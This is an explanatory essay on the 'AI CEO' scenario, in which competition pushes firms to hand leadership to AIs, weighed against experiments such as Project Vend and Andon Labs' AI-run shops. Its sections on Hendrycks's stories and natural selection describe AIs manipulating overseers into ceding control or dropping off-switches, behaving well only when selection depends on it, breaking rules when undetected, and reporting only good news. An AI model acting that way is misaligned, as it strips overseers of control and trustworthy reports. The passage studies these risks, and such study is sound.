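# The "AI CEO" scenario: firms handing leadership to AIs under competitive pressure

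## What is the "AI CEO" scenario?

The "AI CEO" scenario describes how people could lose control of the economy without a sudden takeover by machines. Competing firms hand management to AIs one step at a time, because the AIs do the work better and more cheaply and because rivals are doing the same. Eventually the human leaders keep their titles but have little power. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco, described the scenario three times between March and June 2023, in a paper, an essay for TIME magazine, and another paper with two co-authors. The TIME essay is the shortest and clearest version.

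### The story in TIME

In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, published in TIME on 31 May, Hendrycks (2023) asks the reader to imagine a chief executive with a new AI assistant. The assistant soon becomes an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world, for example by sending email, spending money or directing other AIs. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases, and over time it becomes much better at both than the CEO's employees. So the CEO promotes it, first giving it full control of the inbox and eventually letting it access bank accounts and buy things on its own. Each promotion is an act of delegation, which in this debate means giving an AI a task or decision that used to belong to a person.

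At first the CEO oversees the AI carefully, with people checking its decisions and able to correct or stop them. After months without an error, the CEO checks less, for the sake of efficiency. The CEO then starts giving the AI open-ended goals, such as designing the next model in a product line, planning a marketing campaign or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. The CEO sees firms that restrict their AIs falling behind, and so gives the AI more power and checks it even less. Companies that resist don't survive. Eventually the CEO's role is "largely nominal", autonomous AI corporations run the economy, and people realise too late that they have lost control. Hendrycks expects the same pressures to act on nations.

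The CEO ends up with nominal control, keeping formal authority but no longer making the decisions, or no longer able to judge them. Before any rival appears, the CEO has already given the AI access to the inbox and the bank accounts and begun to cut oversight, because the AI performs well and the CEO wants to save time. A firm with no competitors might therefore go that far. Competition explains only why the CEO can't stop handing over control or take it back.

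The scenario also has a weak step, where the CEO trusts the AI with strategy because it has handled emails and purchases well. A wrong purchase turns up on a bank statement within weeks, but a wrong product plan may take years to show, and even then it is hard to tell whether a person would have chosen better. Months without a visible error are good evidence that the AI can handle the inbox but rather poor evidence that it can plan products, so a sensible CEO might well stop delegating at this point. Much of the disagreement between the scenario's critics and defenders is about whether real executives would stop while rivals were pulling ahead.

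### What the two papers add

Hendrycks (2023) had told a longer version in March in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which compares two fictional futures. In the optimistic one, a lab called OpenMind finds a simple algorithm that learns any task at least as well as a human. OpenMind sells it at a reasonable price, which leaves others little reason to build their own, so a single group of trustworthy researchers shapes nearly all human-level AI. Hendrycks finds this highly improbable. In the "less optimistic story", no one has a monopoly. Many companies run many different AIs, each adapted to its owner's purposes and bound by rules, some of them weak, that its owner chose.

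The path to open-ended goals is more concrete here than in TIME. A company's AI has produced successful targeted ads for a year from detailed human descriptions, and the company realises that it could just ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. The AI needs the means to pursue such a broad goal, so the company gives it bank accounts, as in TIME, but also control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire employees. The last two powers matter more than the money because an AI that decides who works at the firm can influence who is there to check it, and an AI that directs other AIs makes decisions that humans see only indirectly.

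The CEO in the TIME story gives everything away willingly. The March story also includes AIs that manipulate their overseers into delegating more, or persuade them that an easily accessible off-switch is a needless liability. AIs then run the projects that build new AIs, and people lose their influence over what those new AIs are like.

In the March paper, Hendrycks introduces the story as "fictional, speculative, hypothetical" and "far from certain". But a few paragraphs earlier he calls it the realistic one of the two stories, and he tells most of it in the future tense with few ifs. He concludes that, given some basic conditions, natural selection among AIs is assured and only its intensity remains open. He seems to intend the plot as an illustration and to be confident about the mechanism behind it, so the objection that no company will follow these exact steps weakens the argument little.

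*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023) retells the story under the title "Autonomous Economy" and adds a feedback loop. As AIs make more decisions, they deal more with one another, and business accelerates because they evaluate information much faster than people do. People can then no longer follow what is happening, so it makes sense to cede more decisions to AIs, which accelerates business further.

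This changes why oversight ends. The CEO in TIME could keep checking the AI but stops bothering, whereas in the speed loop, checking loses the business. If a supplier's AI quotes a price that holds for ten seconds, a purchasing manager who takes an hour to think it over has in effect turned it down. Even a CEO who rightly distrusts the AI has to choose between checking and keeping the business. The March paper has an early version of this idea in a passage on how time pressure may push firms to outsource important decisions. Hendrycks adds there that people could lose effective control this way even though the AIs were only doing what people had told them to do.

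Hendrycks and colleagues also take the scenario further than TIME does. In their version, AIs take care of almost everything, so people have little reason to acquire skills or knowledge and eventually lose the ability to govern themselves. Their dependence on AIs becomes irreversible.

The phrase "AI CEO" does not appear in the text or captions of the TIME essay or the March paper, or in the parts of the June paper on the corporate race and evolutionary pressures. The nearest terms there are "autonomous AI corporations" in TIME and "AI managers" in both papers. Hendrycks came closer in a comment for Fox News' *Deception is ‘perfectly within the capacity’ of AI robots*, predicting that a Darwinian process would favour AIs over humans "even for politicians and CEOs". The label is slightly misleading shorthand, because in these stories a human remains chief executive to the end.

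### Looms and the collective action problem

Hendrycks explains in both papers why one firm doesn't simply refuse. A company that insists on human labour will not keep up with companies that use AIs, just as a clothing company that insisted on manual looms could not keep up with companies that used industrial ones.

The loom comparison works for labour but less well for leadership. Industrial looms replaced weavers, but mill owners still decided what to weave, whom to sell it to and when to stop the machines. The history of looms therefore doesn't show that competition can push owners aside too. A loom is a poor model for advanced AIs because, as Hendrycks and colleagues insist, they are agents and not merely tools. The analogy makes it plausible that firms will have to adopt AI, but showing that they will also hand it leadership takes a further argument. The speed loop is the best candidate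 in these texts.

The other half of the answer is a collective action problem, in which each party makes the choice that is sensible for itself, but the choices add up to an outcome nobody wanted. The March paper gives the stock example of overfishing, where each fisher does best by catching as much as possible, although none of them wants the fish to disappear. To see how this applies to firms and AIs, suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals each earn 10 while both keep people checking their AIs. If only one drops the checks, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop them, neither gains an edge, and unchecked mistakes reduce each firm's earnings to 7. Each firm earns more by dropping the checks whatever its rival does (14 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 4), so both drop them and earn 7 instead of 10.

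The trap depends on the bold firm earning 14. If unchecked AIs made such expensive mistakes that it earned only 9, each firm would have good reason to keep checking as long as the other did. The collective action problem therefore depends on cutting oversight really giving a firm an advantage, which is an assumption in the 2023 stories.

Hendrycks's starkest example is a hypothetical war in which leaders estimate a 10% chance of losing control if they give their AIs more autonomy and a 100% chance of defeat if they hold back while the enemy goes ahead. Rational leaders may accept the 10% risk. In a companion story in the June paper, military leaders would prefer that every country automate less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. For a firm, the equivalent of defeat is bankruptcy, which is less severe than conquest but just as final.

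Good intentions at a single company therefore change very little. Hendrycks and colleagues look to regulation and international coordination instead, and consider a failure to coordinate and stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. Competition also affects what it means to be in charge. In an appendix to the March paper, Hendrycks observes that people often have only "nominal power" over which AIs to choose, since competition dictates the choice. This is a much broader idea of nominal control than the one in TIME, where the CEO no longer decides. The people in the appendix still make the decision and understand it, but only one option keeps them in business. A CEO could be in their position long before handing any real authority to an AI.

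### Earlier versions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander told a similar story before Hendrycks, in *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2016. In it, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, its workers with robots and its CEO with a "superintelligent business-running algorithm". Each decision is good for profits. A venture capital fund controlled by another algorithm then comes to own the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Once all companies are like this, the economy grows enormously but benefits no one.

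Alexander is more open than Hendrycks about the scenario's weaknesses. He points out that companies are created to sell to people, or to other companies that do, and that people are the ultimate shareholders, so an economy that no longer serves human wants could arise only by accident. This might happen through gradual drift. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and a human customer, and each layer slightly misjudged what the next one needed, the mine might end up serving nobody's purpose. Alexander did not expect this future, and thought a superintelligence would more likely emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

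*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) comes much closer to the version in TIME. Critch, an AI safety researcher, begins with "management assistant" software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate their jobs almost completely by letting the software manage the staff directly, including settling conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even CEOs, and companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The story ends in human extinction,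 as the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with the order changed. In one variant software engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the outcome is the same. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going whichever company or AI takes each step, so fixing or shutting down one of them may not help. This is the same collective action problem, with more attention to the many sequences of events that lead to the same outcome.

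### Three claims in one story

The scenario is persuasive partly because it runs together three claims that need separate support:

1. **Forced handover.** Competition leaves firms no real choice but to delegate their leadership to AIs.
2. **Selection of harmful traits.** The AIs that spread most widely under competition are those that act against people's interests.
3. **Lasting loss of control.** Once AIs manage the firms, people cannot take the decisions back.

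In Hendrycks's account, the three claims reinforce one another. Competition makes people give up control and also favours "selfish" AIs, which tend to spread their own kind or influence at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Selfish AIs then extract more control. But each claim could be true while the other two are false, and evidence for one should not count as evidence for the others. For instance, a survey in which executives report pressure to automate is relevant only to the claim about forced handover.

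Every large firm might have to let an AI run it or go out of business, but the handover would be neither harmful nor permanent if the AIs obeyed the law and reported honestly, and shareholders could dismiss them at any annual meeting. Alexander allows for something like this when imagining that governments might give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy, which would be really good, at least for a while.

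Harmful traits can spread even while humans run the companies. In TIME, Hendrycks gives the example of social media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hook users and discontinue those that don't. The platforms' human executives, or a regulator, could order a different algorithm at any time.

Finally, people can permanently lose control even without competition or a misbehaving AI. The managers of a state railway with no competitors, for example, might leave timetables, maintenance and hiring to an obedient AI system because that is easier. Thirty years later, there could be nobody on the staff who knows how to run a railway. Hendrycks and colleagues describe whole societies becoming dependent on AI in the same way, and name convenience as a cause. The argument for gradual disempowerment is based on a similar worry, that people lose influence over the economy,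 culture and the state as AIs replace them there.

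## Would competition force firms to hand leadership to AIs?

The claim that competition forces firms to hand leadership to AIs depends on two premises. The first is that firms led by AIs perform clearly better than firms led by people, even after paying for the AIs and their mistakes. The second is that market selection is strong, so firms that lag soon shrink, close or copy better-performing rivals. If either premise is false, a chief executive who wants to keep making the decisions can do so for years.

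### How fast a better firm takes over

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI-led firms start with 1% of a market and grow 5 percentage points a year faster than human-led ones. With continuous growth, the ratio of AI-led to human-led sales grows by a factor of e^0.05 each year. To reach half the market, AI-led firms have to raise that ratio from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, which takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 years. After 20 years they still have less than 3% of the market. With an advantage of 50 points, they reach half in ln(99)/0.5, or about 9 years.

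Faster growth by AI-led firms would therefore be slow to force other firms to switch unless the advantage were enormous. AI leadership can spread much faster through imitation, because a human-led firm doesn't have to shrink to become AI-led. Its board can rent the same AI as its rival, but it can't copy the rival's best manager. If firms holding a tenth of the remaining human-led market switched each year, AI-led firms would pass half the market in the seventh year, even if they grew no faster than other firms.

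Investors can also act before sales fall. Share prices depend on expected profits, so shareholders who expect AI-led rivals to win may replace a reluctant chief executive or sell the company to someone who will automate it. New firms can start with AI managers and have no human managers to persuade. Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. He considers new firms with almost no people the main danger to established ones (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Fortune).

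These routes depend on what boards, investors and founders believe about AI leadership, so the pressure could arrive before AIs are competent at running firms. A few expensive public failures could also make it disappear.

### Do AI-led businesses perform better?

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whoever has the lowest cost after adjusting for risk. For an AI, the risks include unreliable work, breaches of rules and damage to the firm's reputation, so an AI manager can be cheaper to run but more expensive overall. To use invented numbers, suppose a human manager costs 100 plus 5 for expected mistakes, and an AI costs 30 plus 80. The firm keeps the human, at 105 against 110. If a better model cuts the cost of the AI's expected mistakes from 80 to 70, the AI's total falls to 100 and the firm gives it the whole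 job. A small improvement can therefore cause a sudden switch within one firm, though real firms may be slower to notice than this cost-minimising one.

In an early test, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues, a team with ties to the University of Cambridge, had 344 students and senior bank executives run a simulated car company. They gave the same job to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, published in Harvard Business Review in September 2024, reports that GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than the best students. It had pursued growth and profit until shocks like those of the pandemic hit demand, whereas those students had kept inventories low and avoided rigid contracts. GPT-4o is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows how an AI can look like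 the better chief executive while conditions stay normal.

Experiments with real money followed in 2025. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

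Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, but thought AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon. It argued that an AI doesn't have to be perfect to be adopted, and in some cases only has to compete with human performance at a lower cost.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got newer models, better tools and an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two AIs drifted into long conversations about "eternal transcendence".

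Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in this phase, but Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite its AI CEO, Cash. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it added little judgment. People also had to step in often. Claudius once mistook a vote on the CEO's name for an election and announced that an employee was now chief executive, and the human overseers had to put Cash back in charge.

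The experiments show that the AI improved, but not that it did better than a person would have, because no human shopkeeper ran a matching shop in either phase.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's other agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. By June 2026 Petersson was much happier with the vending machine in Anthropic's office, and told Lichtenberg that he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also conceded that the AIs do best in simple operations and that shops and cafés are messier.

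In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found that by September $60,000 was left and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk said it was almost as if he were running the store himself, with an AI that had a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager".

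Luna also had a role in dismissing a human employee, which looks like a milestone. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna only recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

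Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its manager Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, placed job advertisements and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but was much worse at the daily routine. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered too much bread on some days and forgot it on others, and once bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs suspected that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fit within the amount of text the model can process at a time. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, according to the company's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

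Within weeks, the café had less than $5,000 left of its original $21,000 or so, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. By November, those costs were a less convincing explanation for the café's poor finances. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

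Two failing shops are weak evidence that AIs manage worse than people, since plenty of new cafés and gift shops with human owners lose money too. They are better evidence against the idea that an AI manager is nearly free, because the AI's fees can use up the revenue of a business this small, though the same fees might be trivial in a large company. The failures also fit the weak step in the TIME story, where AIs move from small tasks to strategy. One of Andon Labs' founders says in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but perhaps lacks something "more strategic" that a profit requires.

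Online businesses should suit an AI better, since they have no fresh food to order. In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI announced it would buy a small software or e-commerce company for up to $1 million, let its AI run nearly everything and try to double revenue within six months. It promised to publish its failures as well, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). In November Skyfall introduced "Steve", which it calls the world's first AI CEO. Steve runs three businesses the company has acquired. Skyfall says monthly revenue at one of them grew 2.3-fold over the last quarter, and revenue at another stabilised after declining for five years. The third had joined only a week earlier.

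These are the best results anyone has reported for an AI chief executive, but there are good reasons to be careful with them:

- They come from a press release by the company that sells Steve, which withholds the names of the businesses, so outsiders can't easily check them.
- They give revenue and not profit, and revenue can rise simply because someone spends more on advertising.
- Steve had been running the first two businesses for "over two months", so some of a quarter's growth may have come before it took over.
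- Small businesses that change hands often get new attention and money, which might have helped under a human manager as well.

Steve is also less of a chief executive than the title suggests. A human owner sets the direction, makes the critical decisions, and sets rules for which actions Steve may take alone, such as refunds of up to $30, and which need approval. Good results under these limits would be evidence for delegating the daily running of a firm, but they wouldn't show that firms gain by handing over the rest.

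### How far has delegation gone?

Firms have delegated the most to AIs where AIs are plainly good at the work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Few companies face fiercer competition than AI developers, and this looks a lot like the early steps of the TIME story. But people still supervised the work, and leading a research project is very different from deciding what the company should do.

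Consumers are delegating too. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect. In 2023, the fictional CEO granted these powers cautiously, one at a time. People now pay $20 a month to hand them over, and no rival is forcing them to, so convenience seems to be enough to bring about this part of the story.

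Chief executives talk about handing their jobs to AI more than they do it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the economist Tyler Cowen in late 2025 that he should be ashamed if OpenAI did not become the first large company with an AI chief executive. Google's Sundar Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's job might be among the easier ones for an AI to do one day. Both men sell AI, so these remarks also promote their products. Altman was also describing a goal he would welcome rather than a step that rivals would force on him.

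Some companies have already announced AI chief executives, but such announcements are poor evidence that a firm has handed leadership to an AI. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon appointed an AI called Tang Yu as chief executive of a subsidiary in 2022, and the spirits company Dictador appointed a robot called Mika the same year. PYMNTS reports that both only supported decisions and that human executives still made the major ones.

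In contrast to the 2023 stories, Petersson expects top executives to keep their jobs but have few colleagues left, because AIs will replace the layers of staff beneath them. Competition could then transform a firm almost completely and still leave a person at its head, though that person might no longer be able to judge what the AIs were doing.

### Why badly run firms survive

The second premise is much older than AI, and economists have tested it. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as setting targets and rewarding good work. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Yet many badly managed firms were still in business. They were more common where competition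 was weak and among family firms passed to the eldest son. So competition weeds out bad management, but slowly and unevenly.

An experiment in India shows that firms can miss large gains from better management. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms around Mumbai and compared them with plants that received only a short diagnosis. Productivity in the first group rose by 17% within a year. The consultants introduced practices that were ordinary in factories elsewhere, such as tracking stock and recording defects. The firms hadn't adopted them earlier mainly because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would be profitable.

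Competitors had not driven these firms out, because good firms could not easily expand. Owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with senior jobs, so a firm could grow only as far as the family had time to manage it. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices, and the other firms in the study had copied few of them.

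Defenders of the AI CEO scenario can reply that a 17% advantage is small compared with what AI might bring. A firm with slightly lower costs than its rivals may keep the difference as profit, which lets the rivals survive. A firm with half their costs can charge less than they need to and still make money. In the market-share example, the larger advantage shortens the time from 92 years to 9. AI might also remove the bottleneck that protected the weak firms in Mumbai. An owner with no more trustworthy relatives to appoint could run another copy of a good AI manager, provided the owner trusts it with the money.

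This is a good reply, but like the loom comparison, it works better for labour than for leadership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends 100 to make its product. Using AI workers cuts this to 50, and also replacing the human chief executive cuts it to 49. Competition would then force every firm to adopt AI workers, but a firm that kept its human chief executive would have costs only about 2% higher than one that didn't. Firms survive much larger cost gaps than that. For competition to force firms to replace their leaders too, a human chief executive would have to cost the firm much more than a salary, through the speed loop or through worse decisions.

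### Gradual or sudden displacement

AI-led firms could replace the others slowly or all at once, depending partly on how well AIs work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish competence at tasks from coordination, the ability to work with others. Competence raises a firm's output at any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel the gains.

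Their numerical example shows how an AI can outperform every individual and still underperform a company. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which is low if either average is low. A team of only coders or only writers scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both scores 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would outscore each person alone, yet a group of its copies would produce less than a mixed human team of the same size that coordinated equally well. Tests that compare an AI with a single executive, like the car company simulation, therefore miss much of what makes human firms productive.

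Coordination works differently because it has a threshold. In the example, output per worker peaks when a firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c is their average coordination score. The human specialists score 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. A score of 0.9 gives 16.5, and 0.99 gives 174. At a score of 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Copies of one AI might reach that score because they can share everything they know and need not have private careers to protect.

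Until firms made up of AIs can outcompete human firms as a whole, AIs mostly displace people inside mixed firms, and employment changes gradually. Human managers may even gain at first, since each can direct more work with the help of AI agents. Past that threshold, the change is sudden. Competition would then force out human leaders, because even a chief executive who never delegated anything would lose the business to a competitor.

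Imas and colleagues consider current AI models still fairly poor at coordinating, and cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks across various benchmarks. Those figures are old for this field, but Imas and colleagues also report that OpenAI researchers still find it hard to get thousands of agents to divide up mathematical work instead of each working alone. Steve had a smaller version of this problem at Skyfall AI, when two of its agents kept handing the same website update back to each other. It then changed its own setup so that a coordinating agent settles such conflicts, which suggests that some of these failures can be fixed.

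The authors stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. Their model also assumes the second premise, since its active firms break even and no newcomer could enter at a profit. "Sudden" therefore means a jump once AIs reach a certain level of ability, and the jump could still take years in a real market. The textile firms around Mumbai, which survived for years without practices that would have raised their productivity by 17%, could not exist in the model.

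## Would competition favour AIs that act against people?

Even if competition forces firms to hand leadership to AIs, the harm depends largely on what those AIs are like. Hendrycks expects the most successful ones to deceive people, seek power and bend rules, even if nobody designs them to.

### Natural selection outside biology

The argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection. Individuals differ from one another (variation), later generations resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so languages, web browsers and AIs can evolve too.

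Hendrycks thinks AIs easily meet all three conditions. Companies and armies want different things from their AIs and adapt them accordingly, which produces variation. Developers build new models from old ones, or at least reuse the designs, data and training methods that worked, and AIs can imitate other AIs, so traits are retained. An AI's fitness is how widely people or other AIs copy, deploy or imitate its kind compared with other kinds. Web browsers show how fitness can work without reproduction. Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product.

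The three conditions show that AIs will evolve, but not in which direction. Hendrycks's argument that they will evolve to be selfish also requires selfish behaviour to raise an AI's fitness. He counts behaviour as selfish even without intent, as with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. By the same standard, an AI that puts people out of work is often selfish, even if it has no concept of a human. The same is true of an AI that helps developers build more capable models that happen to be harder to understand.

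Hendrycks claims that competition favours selfish AIs, but defines selfishness so broadly that this is partly true by definition. If an AI counts as selfish for doing a job more cheaply than a person, competition favours selfish AIs just as it favoured industrial looms. The more alarming claim, that competition favours AIs that lie, break the law or resist correction, needs separate support.

Hendrycks's main argument that competition would favour AIs that act against people is about side-constraints, the rules that limit how an AI may pursue its goal. Suppose one company tells its AI "don't break the law" and a less responsible company tells its own "don't get caught breaking the law". The second AI can do everything the first can and also has some illegal options, so its best option for pursuing its goal is never worse than the first AI's. It may rarely break the law, but it can do so when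 a crime is profitable and unlikely to be detected.

The argument is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the AI can tell when it would get away with a crime. An AI that overestimates its chances would earn more under the strict rule. The argument also assumes that others treat the two AIs alike. A supplier who knows that a firm's AI never lies might deliver on credit without checking the AI's claims, so the strict rule can give an AI options that the other never gets.

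### A worked example

Hendrycks takes the formal basis for all this from the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is fitness, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, meaning how strongly the trait is associated with fitness. The second measures how much the trait changes during copying.

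Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AI agents break rules and have a fitness of 1.2, and the rest have a fitness of 1.0. Let z be 1 for a rule-breaker and 0 for any other agent, so that its average is the share of rule-breakers. Average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05. If copying is faithful, the second term is zero, and the share of rule-breakers rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten such rounds, the share is 86%.

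Suppose that getting caught lowers a rule-breaker's fitness by 0.8, because firms stop using agents like it. If people catch a share q of the rule-breakers, their average fitness is 1.2 − 0.8q. This drops to 1.0 when q is 25%, so rule-breaking declines if people catch more than a quarter of rule-breakers. With a penalty of only 0.2, people would have to catch every rule-breaker just to cancel the advantage.

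The dispute is therefore largely about detection and penalties. Hendrycks seems to agree, since one of his weak side-constraints allows an AI to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. But the firm pays the fine, which lowers the AI's fitness only if the firm or its imitators stop using that kind of AI. A firm that treats fines as a business expense may keep the AI and even buy more copies.

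### AIs that please their users

Tyler Cowen wanted to see more formal modelling. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he asked why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models.

Cowen wanted any such model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please, at least for a while. Most people do not look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. The second is that people can give AIs incentives, as employers do with staff. In the standard theory, an agent that cares only about its average payoff will do the job as well as possible if it pays the employer a fixed fee and keeps the rest of what it earns. A more cautious agent will shirk somewhat. If AIs shirked altogether,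 people might stop investing in them, and selection would again work in people's favour.

The first idea is stronger because it casts doubt on the assumption that rule-breakers would have a fitness of 1.2. But an AI can please its user without serving them, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could spread. An AI manager that reported only good news might please a chief executive for years. Incentives are harder to apply, because current AIs own nothing they could lose under a contract and it is unclear what would count as their pay. A contract would also protect only the person who wrote it, even if it were perfect.

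### Breeding AIs like dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum for natural selection. A process that meets them can still be more or less like evolution in the wild. Engineers change AIs deliberately and sometimes in large leaps, whereas mutations are random and mostly small. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, which mixes the lines of descent that selection works on. Above all, people with some foresight decide which AIs to keep.

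Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet most are friendly because people don't breed from dogs that attack them. An animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard, AIs are still domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release.

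This control could be powerful. Suppose developers in the example above catch nobody but retrain a tenth of the newly copied rule-breakers to follow the rules. The second term of the Price equation is then −0.06/1.1, which outweighs the effect of selection, and the share of rule-breakers falls from 50% to 49.1% despite their 20% advantage. This requires developers to know which agents to retrain.

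Boudry thinks competition between companies would do little to favour AIs that act against people. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. He argues that even hostile states would not want an AI that might turn on them.

Hendrycks anticipated much of this in the appendix where he calls people's power over the choice of AIs nominal. Because competition dictates the choice, he sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, and he thinks nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He adds that breeding out selfishness may fail because an AI that understands its situation can choose to behave well only when that affects whether it is selected. If the breeding does succeed, the tamer AI may lose to a selfish one somebody else has built.

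The first part of this reply proves less than it seems to. Dairy farmers also breed for what the market rewards, and they get cows that give more milk, not ones that attack farmers. If commercial breeding counts as natural selection, natural selection doesn't generally produce selfishness towards the breeder. Boudry and Friederich similarly complain that Hendrycks conflates different definitions of natural selection.

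But the dog analogy has a gap too. Boudry mentions in passing that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals, though not towards their owners. A company might likewise want an AI that obeys its managers but is ruthless with suppliers, competitors and regulators. The airline example doesn't address this problem, because the people at risk in a plane are mostly the ones who buy the tickets, whereas a supplier has no say in which AI its customer uses.

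Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they competed and reproduced without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AIs capable of evolving in this way may emerge soon.

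Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that the feral scenario is further off than those he was answering suggest. He is probably right about the AIs of 2026. But the AI CEO scenario describes a way people could lose control over which AIs are reproduced, because AI managers would choose which AIs their firms use.

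### Selecting for sales and votes

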